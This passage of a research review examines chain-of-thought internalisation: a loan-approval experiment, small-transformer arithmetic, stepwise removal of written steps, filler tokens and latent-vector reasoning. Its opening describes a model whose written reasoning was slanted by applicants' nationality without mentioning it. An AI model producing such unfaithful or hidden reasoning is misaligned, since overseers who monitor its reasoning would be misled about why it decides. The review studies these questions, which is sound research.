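Nationality still affected what the model wrote. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant was a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called the deficit a minor concern and approved the loan when he was Canadian, but described it as a sign of financial strain and rejected him when he was American.

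Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other rules, and the model learned nearly all of them. Training only modestly changed how often the model's reasoning cited the deciding attribute. The frequency rose if citing the attribute correlated with correct decisions in the starting model, and fell otherwise. The starting model treated a surplus of income over expenses as a reason to approve, so citing the surplus or deficit correlated with correct decisions when the rule was to approve applicants with a surplus, but not when it was to approve those with a deficit. This pattern fits the text term of the gradient, which reinforces text that correlates with reward.

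To test whether the model still needed its CoT, Biddulph asked Arditi to make the model give its recommendation immediately. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original instructions and to 81.3% with instructions that no longer asked for an analysis. Guessing would give 50%, since half the applicants were Canadian. Biddulph concludes that the model can do most of the task without its CoT, and he attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But the reliance gap is 18 to 26 points, and nobody trained the model to answer immediately to see whether the gap would close.

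A second test makes it harder to call the reasoning vestigial. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning as it was, and had the model give a new recommendation. If the model had read its decision directly from the application, every recommendation would have changed, but about 85% stayed the same. The model had slanted its reasoning according to nationality without mentioning it, so the reasoning was unfaithful, but the recommendation still depended heavily on it.

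A commenter on the post argued that this reliance is temporary. In the commenter's view, the slanted text is a convenient record of a decision the model has already made, but following it is slightly riskier than looking at the nationality, because the text may come out wrong. The commenter therefore expected the model to read the nationality directly after longer or more varied training. Arditi and colleagues thought the way attention works probably favours using the record. In a follow-up, they let the model add to the unchanged reasoning before deciding, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the reasoning and had the model rewrite it, only about 37% did. The model can therefore override its earlier text if it has room to write more. Nobody tested the commenter's prediction with a longer training run.

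Arditi and colleagues call the research incomplete and below publication standard. They trained only one model, and its earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender as a reason. They also relied on another language model to judge the content of its reasoning. The task was so simple that it never required written reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a model would internalise steps it once needed.

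### Skipped steps in small transformers

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small three-layer transformers from scratch on a task with a real intermediate step, arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In the example 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, the model sees the question, writes the intermediate expression and then gives the answer. Wang and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction on 2 million examples and left reinforcement learning to future work.

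They added two kinds of noise to the training examples, each with its own probability. One replaced a number in the question with a random one. The other replaced the result of the multiplication in the written step, here 18. They always kept the final answer that followed from the original question. After training, they changed the written step and checked whether the model's answer changed with it.

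When the written step contains no noise, a model can predict the answers in the training data perfectly from either the question or the step. The models used the step, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a bias towards simple rules, because getting the answer from the step takes one operation, while getting it from the question takes two. When the noise passed a critical level, the models largely stopped using the step. They tolerated more noise when the question contained three operations, which made answering directly from the question harder.

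A single model could also change its method during training. With noise in 1% of questions and 10% of written steps, it first calculated the answer from the step. Later, when the question and the step disagreed, it spread its predictions almost evenly over all possible answers. Finally, it calculated the answer from the question and ignored the step. In runs where the step was at least as reliable as the question, the model never reached that last stage.

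In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model's own mistakes could act as this noise, since outcome rewards also reinforce correct answers that follow faulty text. But Wang and colleagues held the noise constant, whereas outcome rewards also train the text, which became more accurate in Wen and colleagues' study. If the written steps improve faster than the direct route, the model gains less and less by skipping them. The small transformers show that a model can learn to write a step and later stop using it, but not whether the written steps or the direct route would improve faster under outcome rewards.

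### What can keep the text in use

Habit is one reason to doubt that dependence will fade. The transformers trained without noise kept using the written step even though they could have done equally well without it. Yu and colleagues saw the text's causal importance fall on 19 of their 40 tasks, but the text tended to matter most at the end of training on the tasks where it had mattered at the start (a rank correlation of 0.40). The model also mostly kept using its reasoning where it needed it. On tasks where the final text was either causally important or enough for an outside model to work out the answer, training with reasoning achieved accuracy 18 points higher than training to answer directly.

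The KL penalty also preserves habits, but it protects the model's written text much more than the model's dependence on that text. In an all-correct group, the penalty is the only active term of the GRPO objective, and it pulls the text back towards what the reference copy would write. However, it compares token probabilities only on texts that the model has written. If the written steps and the direct route both lead to 408, they give that answer nearly the same probability, so the penalty is nearly the same whichever one the model uses. In the loan experiment, which included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, the model mentioned nationality about as often as before, while its decisions changed completely.

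Hard questions do more to sustain the dependence on written reasoning, because a model that skips necessary steps on them loses reward. They also supply much of the training signal late in a run, when the sampled answers to an easy question mostly all earn the same reward and so provide no signal. DAPO increases the share of hard questions by replacing such easy ones with questions that the model still sometimes gets wrong. The same weights produce the text for easy and hard questions, so a habit of writing and using steps on hard questions may carry over to easy ones. A model trained only on loan applications has no hard questions to keep up the habit.

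If the reward is the same whether or not the model uses its text, dependence on that text could fall, rise or stay the same. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that the number of reasoning tokens rises, peaks and then falls as a reasoning model trains on a task. The fall may not reflect less dependence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer tokens to correct them and may depend just as much on the tokens that remain.

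Dependence will fall steadily only if ignoring the text brings some advantage. It can do so when answering directly is more reliable than using the written reasoning, as the commenter expected for loan applications and as Wang and colleagues arranged with their noise. A token penalty can also create an advantage, because it makes the reward for a correct answer higher after ten tokens than after a thousand.

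## The case that internalisation must be trained for: removing the written steps

Results on some tasks support the view that models seldom internalise written reasoning unless trained to do so. On these tasks, a network trained only on questions and answers learns very little, but the same network can learn to answer without writing out steps if its training data includes the steps at first and later omits them. Multiplication of long numbers is the best-studied example.

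### Handing over a teacher's activations

The distillation method that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023 trains a student to answer from a selection of a teacher's activations, and an emulator to predict those activations from the question. While the teacher writes T tokens of reasoning, its L layers produce a grid of activation vectors, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The method takes one vector from each row, along a diagonal. For layer l, it takes the vector at token

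$$t_l=\min\big(\lfloor 1+\Delta(l-1)\rfloor,\ T\big)$$

where Δ sets the spacing. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and the reasoning for a product of two five-digit numbers takes 75 tokens. A spacing of about 3.2 then leads from the lowest layer at the first token to the highest layer at the last.

The student gets these vectors in place of its own activations right after the question. The emulator predicts one of them in each of its layers, and it learns by minimising the squared distance

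$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert z_l-\hat z_l\rVert^2$$

between the teacher's vectors z and its own predictions ẑ. The emulator's lowest layer has to match the teacher before the teacher has written any step, and each higher layer has to match it a few tokens further on.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of vectors. On products of two four-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small reached 100% validation accuracy with the vectors along the diagonal, but only 29.9% with those from the first reasoning token alone, about the same as a model trained to answer directly.

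In word problems, unlike in multiplication, the teacher can write the same step in more than one way. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, it may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator trained to minimise squared distance would predict the average of the two sets of activations, which matches neither. Deng and colleagues therefore had the emulator predict several possible vectors, each tied to a token the teacher might write at that point. This raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 11.2% to 20.2%.

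Before the final joint training of emulator and student, GPT-2 Medium solved 9.4% of the word problems, and the emulator's predictions, when translated back into words, resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards it solved 21.9%, and the translated predictions no longer made sense. When the final training updated only the student, accuracy reached 13.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the internal process depart from the teacher's.

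With this method, GPT-2 Small got only 10% of five-digit products right, while GPT-2 Medium got 96%. Deng and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 Small's 12 layers might be too few for the calculation, but researchers soon showed with a simpler method that 12 were enough.

### Removing the steps a token at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced the three networks with a single model and a schedule for removing its written reasoning, a method they call stepwise internalisation. The model first learns to write the full reasoning and the answer. They then delete tokens from the start of the reasoning and continue training on the shortened examples until no reasoning is left.

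Let x be the question, z₁ to z_m the reasoning tokens, y the answer and s the number of tokens deleted so far. At every stage, training minimises

$$-\log P_\theta\big(y,\ z_{1+\min(s,m)},\dots,z_m \mid x\big)$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the remaining steps followed by the right answer. With s = 0, this is ordinary training on worked examples. Once s reaches m, only the answer remains, and the loss is the same as in direct training. The two methods end with the same objective, but the stepwise model arrives there with weights that already solve most of the problem.

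For 12 × 34, the written steps are the partial products 48 and 360. Every number in the training data is written with its last digit first, which makes the digits easier to predict because carries start from the units. The question becomes 2 1 × 4 3, and the answer 408 becomes 8 0 4.

| Tokens removed | Written steps that remain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
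| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

After two removals, the model still writes 360 but no longer writes 48, so it needs 48, or something equivalent, in its activations when it produces the answer. After six removals, it writes neither number, so it needs both, or their equivalents, in its activations.

The schedule is linear. At update t, the number of deleted tokens is

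$$s(t)=\Big\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T}\Big\rfloor$$

where T is now the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training data) and Δ, here a removal rate, is the number of tokens deleted per epoch. Deng, Choi and Shieber used Δ = 8. With 808,000 multiplication examples and 32 examples per update, the model had about 3,160 updates to adjust to each deletion. Products of two nine-digit numbers come with about 246 reasoning tokens, so removing them all takes 31 epochs.

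Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, which made early runs unstable. The optimiser scales its updates using statistics of past gradients, which no longer apply after a deletion, so Deng, Choi and Shieber reset them each time. They also deleted s + o tokens instead of s, where o is a random whole number with probability proportional to e^(−λo). With λ = 4, o is 0 about 98% of the time, and otherwise the model gets early practice at the next stage.

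Deleting tokens from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning. The model can spread the first steps over the whole question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, and the model would have to fit them into the few positions just before the answer. Training on seven-digit numbers also failed when the deletion rate was 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8.

Even with all these measures, accuracy in the seven-digit run fell to zero at one point before it recovered. The runs without the optimiser reset or the random offset never fully recovered. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, yet one learned the task and the other failed, so a variant that failed once might succeed on another attempt.

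### Results on multiplication and word problems

All the multiplication results below are for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. The columns give the number of digits in each factor.

| Training method | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Distillation from a teacher | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Stepwise internalisation | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
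| Writing the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same 12-layer model reached 10% accuracy on five-digit products with distillation and 95% with stepwise training. Deng, Choi and Shieber point out that distillation confines the reasoning to one column of activations at the end of the question, while stepwise training lets the model use every position in the question. The number of layers alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model can internalise.

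These results apply to the models of their time. With five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 4% of the time when answering directly and 77% of the time when writing out the steps. GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps for multiplying eleven-digit numbers, but with some of them removed it still answered over 70% correctly, four times as fast as with full reasoning.

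On GSM8K, the method helped less.

| Training method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 13% | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| Distillation from a teacher | 20% | 22% | – | – |
| Stepwise internalisation | 30% | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| Writing the steps | 41% | 44% | 74% | 68% |

Without written steps, Mistral 7B scored 51%, above GPT-4's 44% but 17 points below Mistral's own score with them. Stepwise training closed 61% of the gap between direct answers and written steps for GPT-2 Small, 43% for Mistral and only 7% for Phi-3. Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, but a stronger model doesn't necessarily internalise the steps more completely.

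### Inside a trained multiplication model

Depth can't explain why direct training fails at multiplication, because the same network can learn it through stepwise training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the cause in the smallest model that showed this difference, which had two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. Stepwise internalisation reached 100% accuracy after 13 epochs. Direct training stayed at about 1% even after 60 epochs, and did no better with a 12-layer model.

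Long multiplication shows where the difficulty lies. Number the digits of the two factors, a and b, from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product, c_k, then follows from

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor$$

where r_k is the carry out of column k and ĉ_k is the running sum. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. In a four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the right needs four products of its own, plus a carry that depends on six more.

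The directly trained model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. By the end it got about 81% of individual digits right, but hardly any complete products. Only the middle digits still produced a training signal, but their loss had stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change to the weights would improve.

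They then examined how the stepwise model succeeds. When they swapped a digit in the question, the stepwise model's predictions changed for the product digits that depend on it, while the directly trained model missed many of these connections. A linear readout could also recover the running sum much more accurately from the stepwise model's activations than from the directly trained model's.

The attention patterns suggest how the model multiplies. In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and the model stores information about that pair at the current position. Different positions store different pairs. When the model writes a digit of the product, heads in the second layer attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit, these are a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, along with the pairs that determine the carry. In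 the model's last layer, the representations of the even digits lie at the corners of one pentagon and those of the odd digits at the corners of another, a pattern absent from the directly trained model.

This internal procedure differs somewhat from the one the model used to write out. The training text multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, giving rows such as 48 and 360, then added them. The trained model instead multiplies single digits and groups the products by column. It seems to have learned from the written steps which quantities matter, but not to calculate in the same order. Bai and colleagues analysed only part of the network, but on their account the model is a borderline case of internalisation in the strict sense, where the same computation moves from the text into the activations.

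They also taught the model multiplication without any written reasoning. While training it to answer directly, they added a second loss that trained two attention heads in the second layer to predict the running sum at every digit. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy, so this task does not require gradually removing text. Direct training alone failed because it gave the model no usable guidance about the intermediate values. Either written steps or the extra loss can provide that guidance.

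### One layer per stage on parity

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that gradually removing the written steps can succeed where training on answers fails. In their task, parity, the input is n bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The same k bits count every time, but the model must learn which ones from examples. With n = 30 and k = 16, there are about 145 million possible sets.

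A model that multiplies 15 of the 16 relevant bits is right exactly half the time, no better than chance, because the missing bit is as often −1 as +1. The gradient therefore gives almost no indication of which bits to include. According to an earlier theorem that Huang and colleagues build on, training on answers alone can end up no better than always outputting 0 if k grows in proportion to n and the gradients contain small, unfavourable errors. This holds for any number of examples and updates polynomial in n.

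Written steps break the problem into small parts: the relevant bits are multiplied in pairs, then the results are multiplied in pairs, and so on until one product, the answer, remains. For k = 16, this gives rows of 8, 4, 2 and 1 products. To learn each product, a model has to find only two relevant values, which takes a manageable number of examples.

Stepwise internalisation as Deng, Choi and Shieber describe it would remove the products one by one, which takes k − 1 stages. Huang and colleagues remove a whole row at a time, so they need only log₂ k stages. For k = 16, training proceeds as follows:

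- In stage 1, the model sees all the written products, and its first layer learns the 8 products of input bits.
- In stage 2, zeros replace those 8 products in the text. The first layer now computes them in its activations, and the second layer learns to multiply them in pairs.
- In stage 3, zeros replace the next 4 products as well, and the third layer learns the following row.
- In stage 4, only the final answer remains as a target, and the fourth layer learns to multiply the last two values.

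A layer learns its row by putting half of its attention on each of the two relevant values. Their average is 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they agree. A fixed function then turns 0 into −1 and ±1 into +1, which gives the product of the two values. Once a layer has learned this, its gradients become extremely small. The training procedure rounds every attention weight to a whole number after each update, which cancels the small updates from these gradients and keeps earlier layers intact while later ones learn.

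Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers learns parity this way with high probability when n is large enough. Each stage needs slightly more than n² fresh examples and a single update, so the whole curriculum needs roughly n² log k examples. The trained model answers in one forward pass, with an error that shrinks rapidly as n grows. They also trained a four-layer model with n = 30 and k = 16. The loss jumped at the start of each new stage and quickly fell again, and the model ended with 100% accuracy after 2,000 updates.

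This explains why a curriculum can help, because each stage adds only one new operation on values the model already has. However, the proof builds much of the solution into the network. Training changes only the attention weights, while fixed gates and a fixed attention mask assign each row of products to its own layer. The final model no longer writes out the intermediate values, but it still has k − 1 positions after the input, nearly all of them blank, where it computes the products in parallel. Models that reason over filler tokens also keep this extra space.

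### Longer reasoning and larger models

Parity and multiplication have little in common with the reasoning of current models, which can run to thousands of tokens and seldom follows a fixed recipe. Even the GSM8K reasoning in the stepwise experiments consisted only of equations and had a median length of about 20 tokens. Removing 10,000 tokens at 8 per epoch would take 1,250 passes through the training data. Removing larger blocks would be faster, but Huang and colleagues note that ordinary reasoning has no explicit hierarchy to show where one stage should end and the next begin.

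In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-chat, without a gradual schedule. They had the model answer each question with some form of written reasoning, usually several times, and kept the majority answer. They then discarded the reasoning and trained the model to give that answer directly. The method needs only a set of questions, without correct solutions from outside.

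The method worked well on several tasks. When asked to join the last letters of two words, Llama got 30% right answering directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After distillation, it got 98% right without rephrasing. Part of this improvement had little to do with the reasoning, because training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy to 69.5%. On a second task, following a series of coin flips described in words, distillation raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, close to the 77.2% achieved with rephrasing. On trivia questions accompanied by misleading opinions, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 81.3%, above the 76.0% of the two-step procedure the model had learned from.

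Training the model to answer without written steps did not work on complex mathematics that requires a CoT. Yu, Xu and colleagues compare this with people, who can't do some tasks without deliberate thought. The necessary calculation may not fit into one forward pass, or the model might have learned to do it with a gradual curriculum. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The partial success of stepwise training on GSM8K suggests that the training method matters, but that evidence comes from much smaller models.

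The tasks that did transfer hardly test the internalisation of long reasoning. Rephrasing a question mainly helps a model understand the task, and a model can learn to do that without learning to carry out a chain of calculations internally. The distilled model also averaged about 25 tokens per response on the two-letter task, so it may still have written out some of the work.

More recent work uses reasoning models as teachers. *Masked Distillation*, by Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, distils Qwen3-4B into a 0.5-billion-parameter student on GSM8K and on Countdown, a number puzzle that requires search. It compares students trained on the teacher's full reasoning with students that see 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of it and learn to predict the solution. It also varies whether the student learns from the teacher's responses or from its own, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. The experiments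 test how much written reasoning a student needs during training and how the amount affects its performance on unfamiliar problems.

### What outcome rewards leave out

Proponents of this view conclude that outcome rewards are unlikely to make a model internalise long computations by accident. GRPO never removes a written step, and it doesn't give the model a teacher's activations or the correct value of a running sum to learn from. A model trained with GRPO may write 48 and 360 thousands of times and never have to produce their sum, 408, without writing them first.

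Stepwise training also gets a model through a period of poor performance, while outcome rewards push it back towards the written steps. In the stepwise seven-digit run, accuracy fell to zero, but training continued on the shortened examples and the loss still included the right answer to every question. GRPO trains only on the model's own answers, so a question provides no signal when every attempt fails. When only the responses that skip a step fail, GRPO discourages skipping it.

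Variation among the model's responses could still produce something like a curriculum, since some responses will leave out a step that the model can already do internally. But without a penalty on length, nothing makes the model leave out the next step too.

### Tasks that need no curriculum

This conclusion can't be extended to every task, since researchers chose parity and multiplication partly because direct training fails on them. Even for multiplication, that failure depends on the data. Bai and colleagues' directly trained models got about 1% of four-digit products right after training on 80,800 examples. In Deng and colleagues' 2023 experiments, GPT-2 Medium reached 76% after direct training on ten times as many examples, although it had also been pretrained on ordinary text.

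Mixing easy and hard problems can also help a model learn to answer without written steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that trained on problems of varying length and solved 90% of five-digit products without written steps. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-2 Small learned products of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer ones. The easier problems gave both models a kind of curriculum, without anyone removing reasoning steps. Outcome-reward training can include the same kind of mixture. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that such training needs some easy problems before a model will learn to write its steps, and those problems might also help it learn to answer directly.

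*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way models receive the numbers. Digits written in a row are far from the digits they have to combine with. If a grid holds the products of all pairs of digits, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can carry out the multiplication. Language models read digits in a row, so they do face this difficulty. But it depends on the combination of task, format and network, so it doesn't show that every multi-step computation needs special training.

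A pretrained model may also already have most of the skills it needs. Llama learned to join letters from 200 questions and its own filtered answers, with no intermediate stages. In the loan-approval experiment, a model trained only with outcome rewards learned a rule that it could apply to most cases without writing any reasoning. Neither task needed a long chain of steps, so these results don't contradict those on parity. The case for a curriculum is strongest when the answer depends on many intermediate values and a partly correct method gets no reward. It is much weaker for tasks that a model can learn directly from answers.

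## Training models to reason in filler tokens and hidden states

Some methods for explicit internalisation keep the extra forward passes that a CoT provides but remove the readable reasoning. Between the question and the answer, the model processes meaningless tokens such as dots, or feeds its own activations back in as input, so it can still do more computation than when it answers immediately.

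### Dots in place of partial sums

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a transformer can use a row of dots to compute. Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each column of digits is added separately and carries are ignored. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because both columns of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, which leaves 0 without the carry.

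A written solution lists the sum of every pair: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The model then only has to find a third number that cancels one of these sums, as 27 cancels 83. In the filler version, dots replace this list. Pfau and colleagues describe how a network could still solve the problem. In one layer, each dot would attend to a different pair of numbers and compute their sum. The next layer would check for a third number that cancels it, and the answer token would then check whether any dot has a match.

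They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples, half with the pair sums written out and half with dots. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. A model trained only on immediate answers, for five times as long, reached 66%, close to guessing. Both models could learn the task on lists of six numbers.

To check that the dots contributed to the answer, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14 numbers with 184 dots and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots. A list of 14 numbers has 91 pairs, so an efficient method should need only about half the dots.

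The model learned to use the dots only from certain kinds of training examples. Training on dots alone left accuracy on lists of 14 numbers at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues also trained the model on a mix of dots and written solutions that went through the numbers three at a time and checked a second digit only if the first digits had cancelled out. In eight of nine runs, the skill learned from the written solutions did not transfer to dots, and in the ninth the model hardly used the dots.

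A network can compute all the pair sums at the same time, so each written sum is an example of what it could compute at one dot. A row of dots can't reproduce a sequence in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Ordinary written reasoning often has this dependence, so training a model to write it may not teach the model to compute over dots.

### Width without depth

Unlike a written step, a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer, because it is the same token whatever the network has computed. The network can therefore process all the dots at once. A hundred dots give it a hundred more positions in which to store and combine values, but the number of layers still limits how many operations it can perform in sequence.

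Adding a polynomial number of dots makes the model's equivalent circuit larger but not deeper, so the model stays within TC⁰. The dots can help it check many combinations in parallel, as in 3SUM. But if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model with only dots can't track five objects through an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements, while a model that writes out its steps can.

In 2024, commercial models didn't seem to benefit from filler. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. More recent models gain somewhat. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) placed filler between the question and the answer and gave the models five worked examples in the same format. On a task called two-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%.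 On a two-step question about the position of a letter, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

These gains are evidence that models can make some use of filler without specially constructed training data. But they are much smaller than the gains in Pfau and colleagues' experiments, and they don't show whether the ability comes from pretraining or from later reinforcement learning.

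### Feeding hidden states back as input

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that adds depth as well as width. A hidden state is the list of activations at one position after a given layer. Coconut uses the hidden state after the last layer as the next input, without sampling a token. Special markers open and close this phase, after which the model returns to writing ordinary text. Researchers call reasoning in hidden states latent reasoning.

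In a 12-layer network, a computation that uses six of these vectors can pass through 7 × 12 = 84 layers before the answer, while one that uses six dots can pass through only 12. A hidden state can also carry much more information than a single sampled word.

Coconut's training schedule follows the stepwise removal of text by Deng, Choi and Shieber, except that vectors take the place of each step removed. At stage k, the first k written steps give way to kc vectors, where c is the number of vectors per step. Training then minimises

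$$-\log P_\theta\big(s_{k+1},\dots,s_m,\,y \mid x,\,h_1,\dots,h_{kc}\big)$$

where x is the question, s₁ to s_m are the written steps, y is the answer and the h's are the vectors. For 12 × 34 with c = 2, the first stage would replace the line 12 × 30 = 360 with two vectors, and the model would still write the other two lines. After three stages, it would produce six vectors and then 408.

The loss does not compare the vectors with the number 360. Training changes them only to make the remaining text easier to predict, so they may end up representing something quite different from the step they replaced. The model also has to compute the vectors one after another during training, which is slow. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that this limited Coconut to six vectors.

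### Results on mathematics and planning

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of planning problems they created. A ProsQA problem lists statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The model has to find a path of up to six statements among many that don't lead to the answer. The pause tokens in the results below are a kind of filler token.

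| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| Hidden states, no curriculum | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum, pause tokens in place of the steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Curriculum, hidden states in place of the steps (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Stepwise internalisation, token by token | 30.0% | 98.2% |
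| Writing the steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |

Without the curriculum, hidden states didn't improve performance on either task. The model could have used them to carry out steps in sequence, but it didn't learn to from questions and answers alone. This supports the view that internalisation has to be part of the training design, although Hao and colleagues used supervised training rather than outcome rewards.

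On GSM8K, a model using hidden states scored 10 points higher than one trained on the same curriculum with pause tokens, so the extra depth probably helped. On ProsQA, almost all of the improvement came from the curriculum, and a model with neither hidden states nor pause tokens did about as well. Hao and colleagues conclude that computational capacity may not limit performance on this task.

Hao and colleagues think Coconut succeeds on ProsQA because it keeps several paths open as it searches, whereas written reasoning commits to one path at each step. When they made the model write its next step after one vector, it spread its probability over several categories, with at most 0.33 on any of them. After a second vector, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch from the one that had been most probable. But a model without the vectors reached almost the same accuracy, so the search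 isn't necessary for high accuracy.

### Vectors that may not affect the answer

CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to reason in vectors without a gradual schedule. The same model acts as a teacher that writes out its reasoning and a student that runs through a fixed number of vectors instead. CODI trains the model to give correct answers and also brings the student's hidden state just before the answer closer to the teacher's.

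Researchers disagree about how much the vectors in such models contribute. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that perturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect on its answers, and describes the vectors as placeholders. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that, in each of four systems that reason about images, at least one kind of uninformative replacement for the vectors left accuracy roughly unchanged.

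On mathematics problems, Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's first vector often decoded to an intermediate value in the calculation. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) cites similar preliminary evidence from correctly answered problems. But a vector can contain a value that doesn't affect the answer, so decoding alone can't show that the model uses it.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) suggests that the influence is weak because the training signal consists of words, which only loosely constrain vectors that can take any value. Small errors build up from step to step, and the vectors often become nearly identical. The paper proposes replacing them with tokens from a fixed set, which the model can predict like ordinary words.

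### How the influence changes during training

Most of these experiments examined models after training had finished. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) saved copies of Coconut and CODI models throughout training and tested each copy in two ways.

First, they changed one statement in a ProsQA problem so that the other of the two answers became correct. A search program confirmed the change for 405 problems. They then measured what they call counterfactual responsiveness, the share of originally correct answers that switch to the new correct answer. A model that follows the path of statements should switch its answer.

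Second, they kept the question the same and replaced all the vectors with random noise of the same magnitude. If the answer depends on the vectors' contents, it should often change. The test is a form of activation patching, in which researchers overwrite part of a network's activations and observe the effect. The figures below are for Coconut in GPT-2.

| Epoch | Vectors | Accuracy | Counterfactual responsiveness | Answers changed by noise |
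|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 68% | 72% | 10% |
| 15 | 2 | 80% | 68% | 6% |
| 16 | 3 | 84% | 38% | 6% |
| 20 | 3 | 91% | 28% | 4% |
| 48 | 6 | 97% | 17% | 0% |

As accuracy rose, the model's answers depended less on both the path of statements and the vectors. By epoch 48, noise changed no answers. Jin and colleagues also swapped the vectors between the original and edited versions of each problem, which changed only 2 of 2,430 answers. The final model must have relied on something else in the question. A model that wrote out its steps had a responsiveness of 73%, while one trained on answers alone had 0.3%. CODI's responsiveness was close to zero from the start and reached only 4%.

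Responsiveness dropped most sharply between epochs 15 and 16, when a vector replaced the third written step. The drop was largest for problems that need only three steps, which then had no written reasoning left. When Jin and colleagues trained for six more epochs before removing that step, the drop came six epochs later. The same pattern appeared in two further runs with different random seeds and in a run with a model of about a billion parameters.

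On 345 problems at epoch 48, the model got 97% right after edits that left the correct answer unchanged, but only 21% after edits that changed it. This suggests that the edits don't lower accuracy simply by confusing the model. Jin and colleagues point out that the comparison has limits, because a model that ignores every edit would also do well when the answer stays the same.

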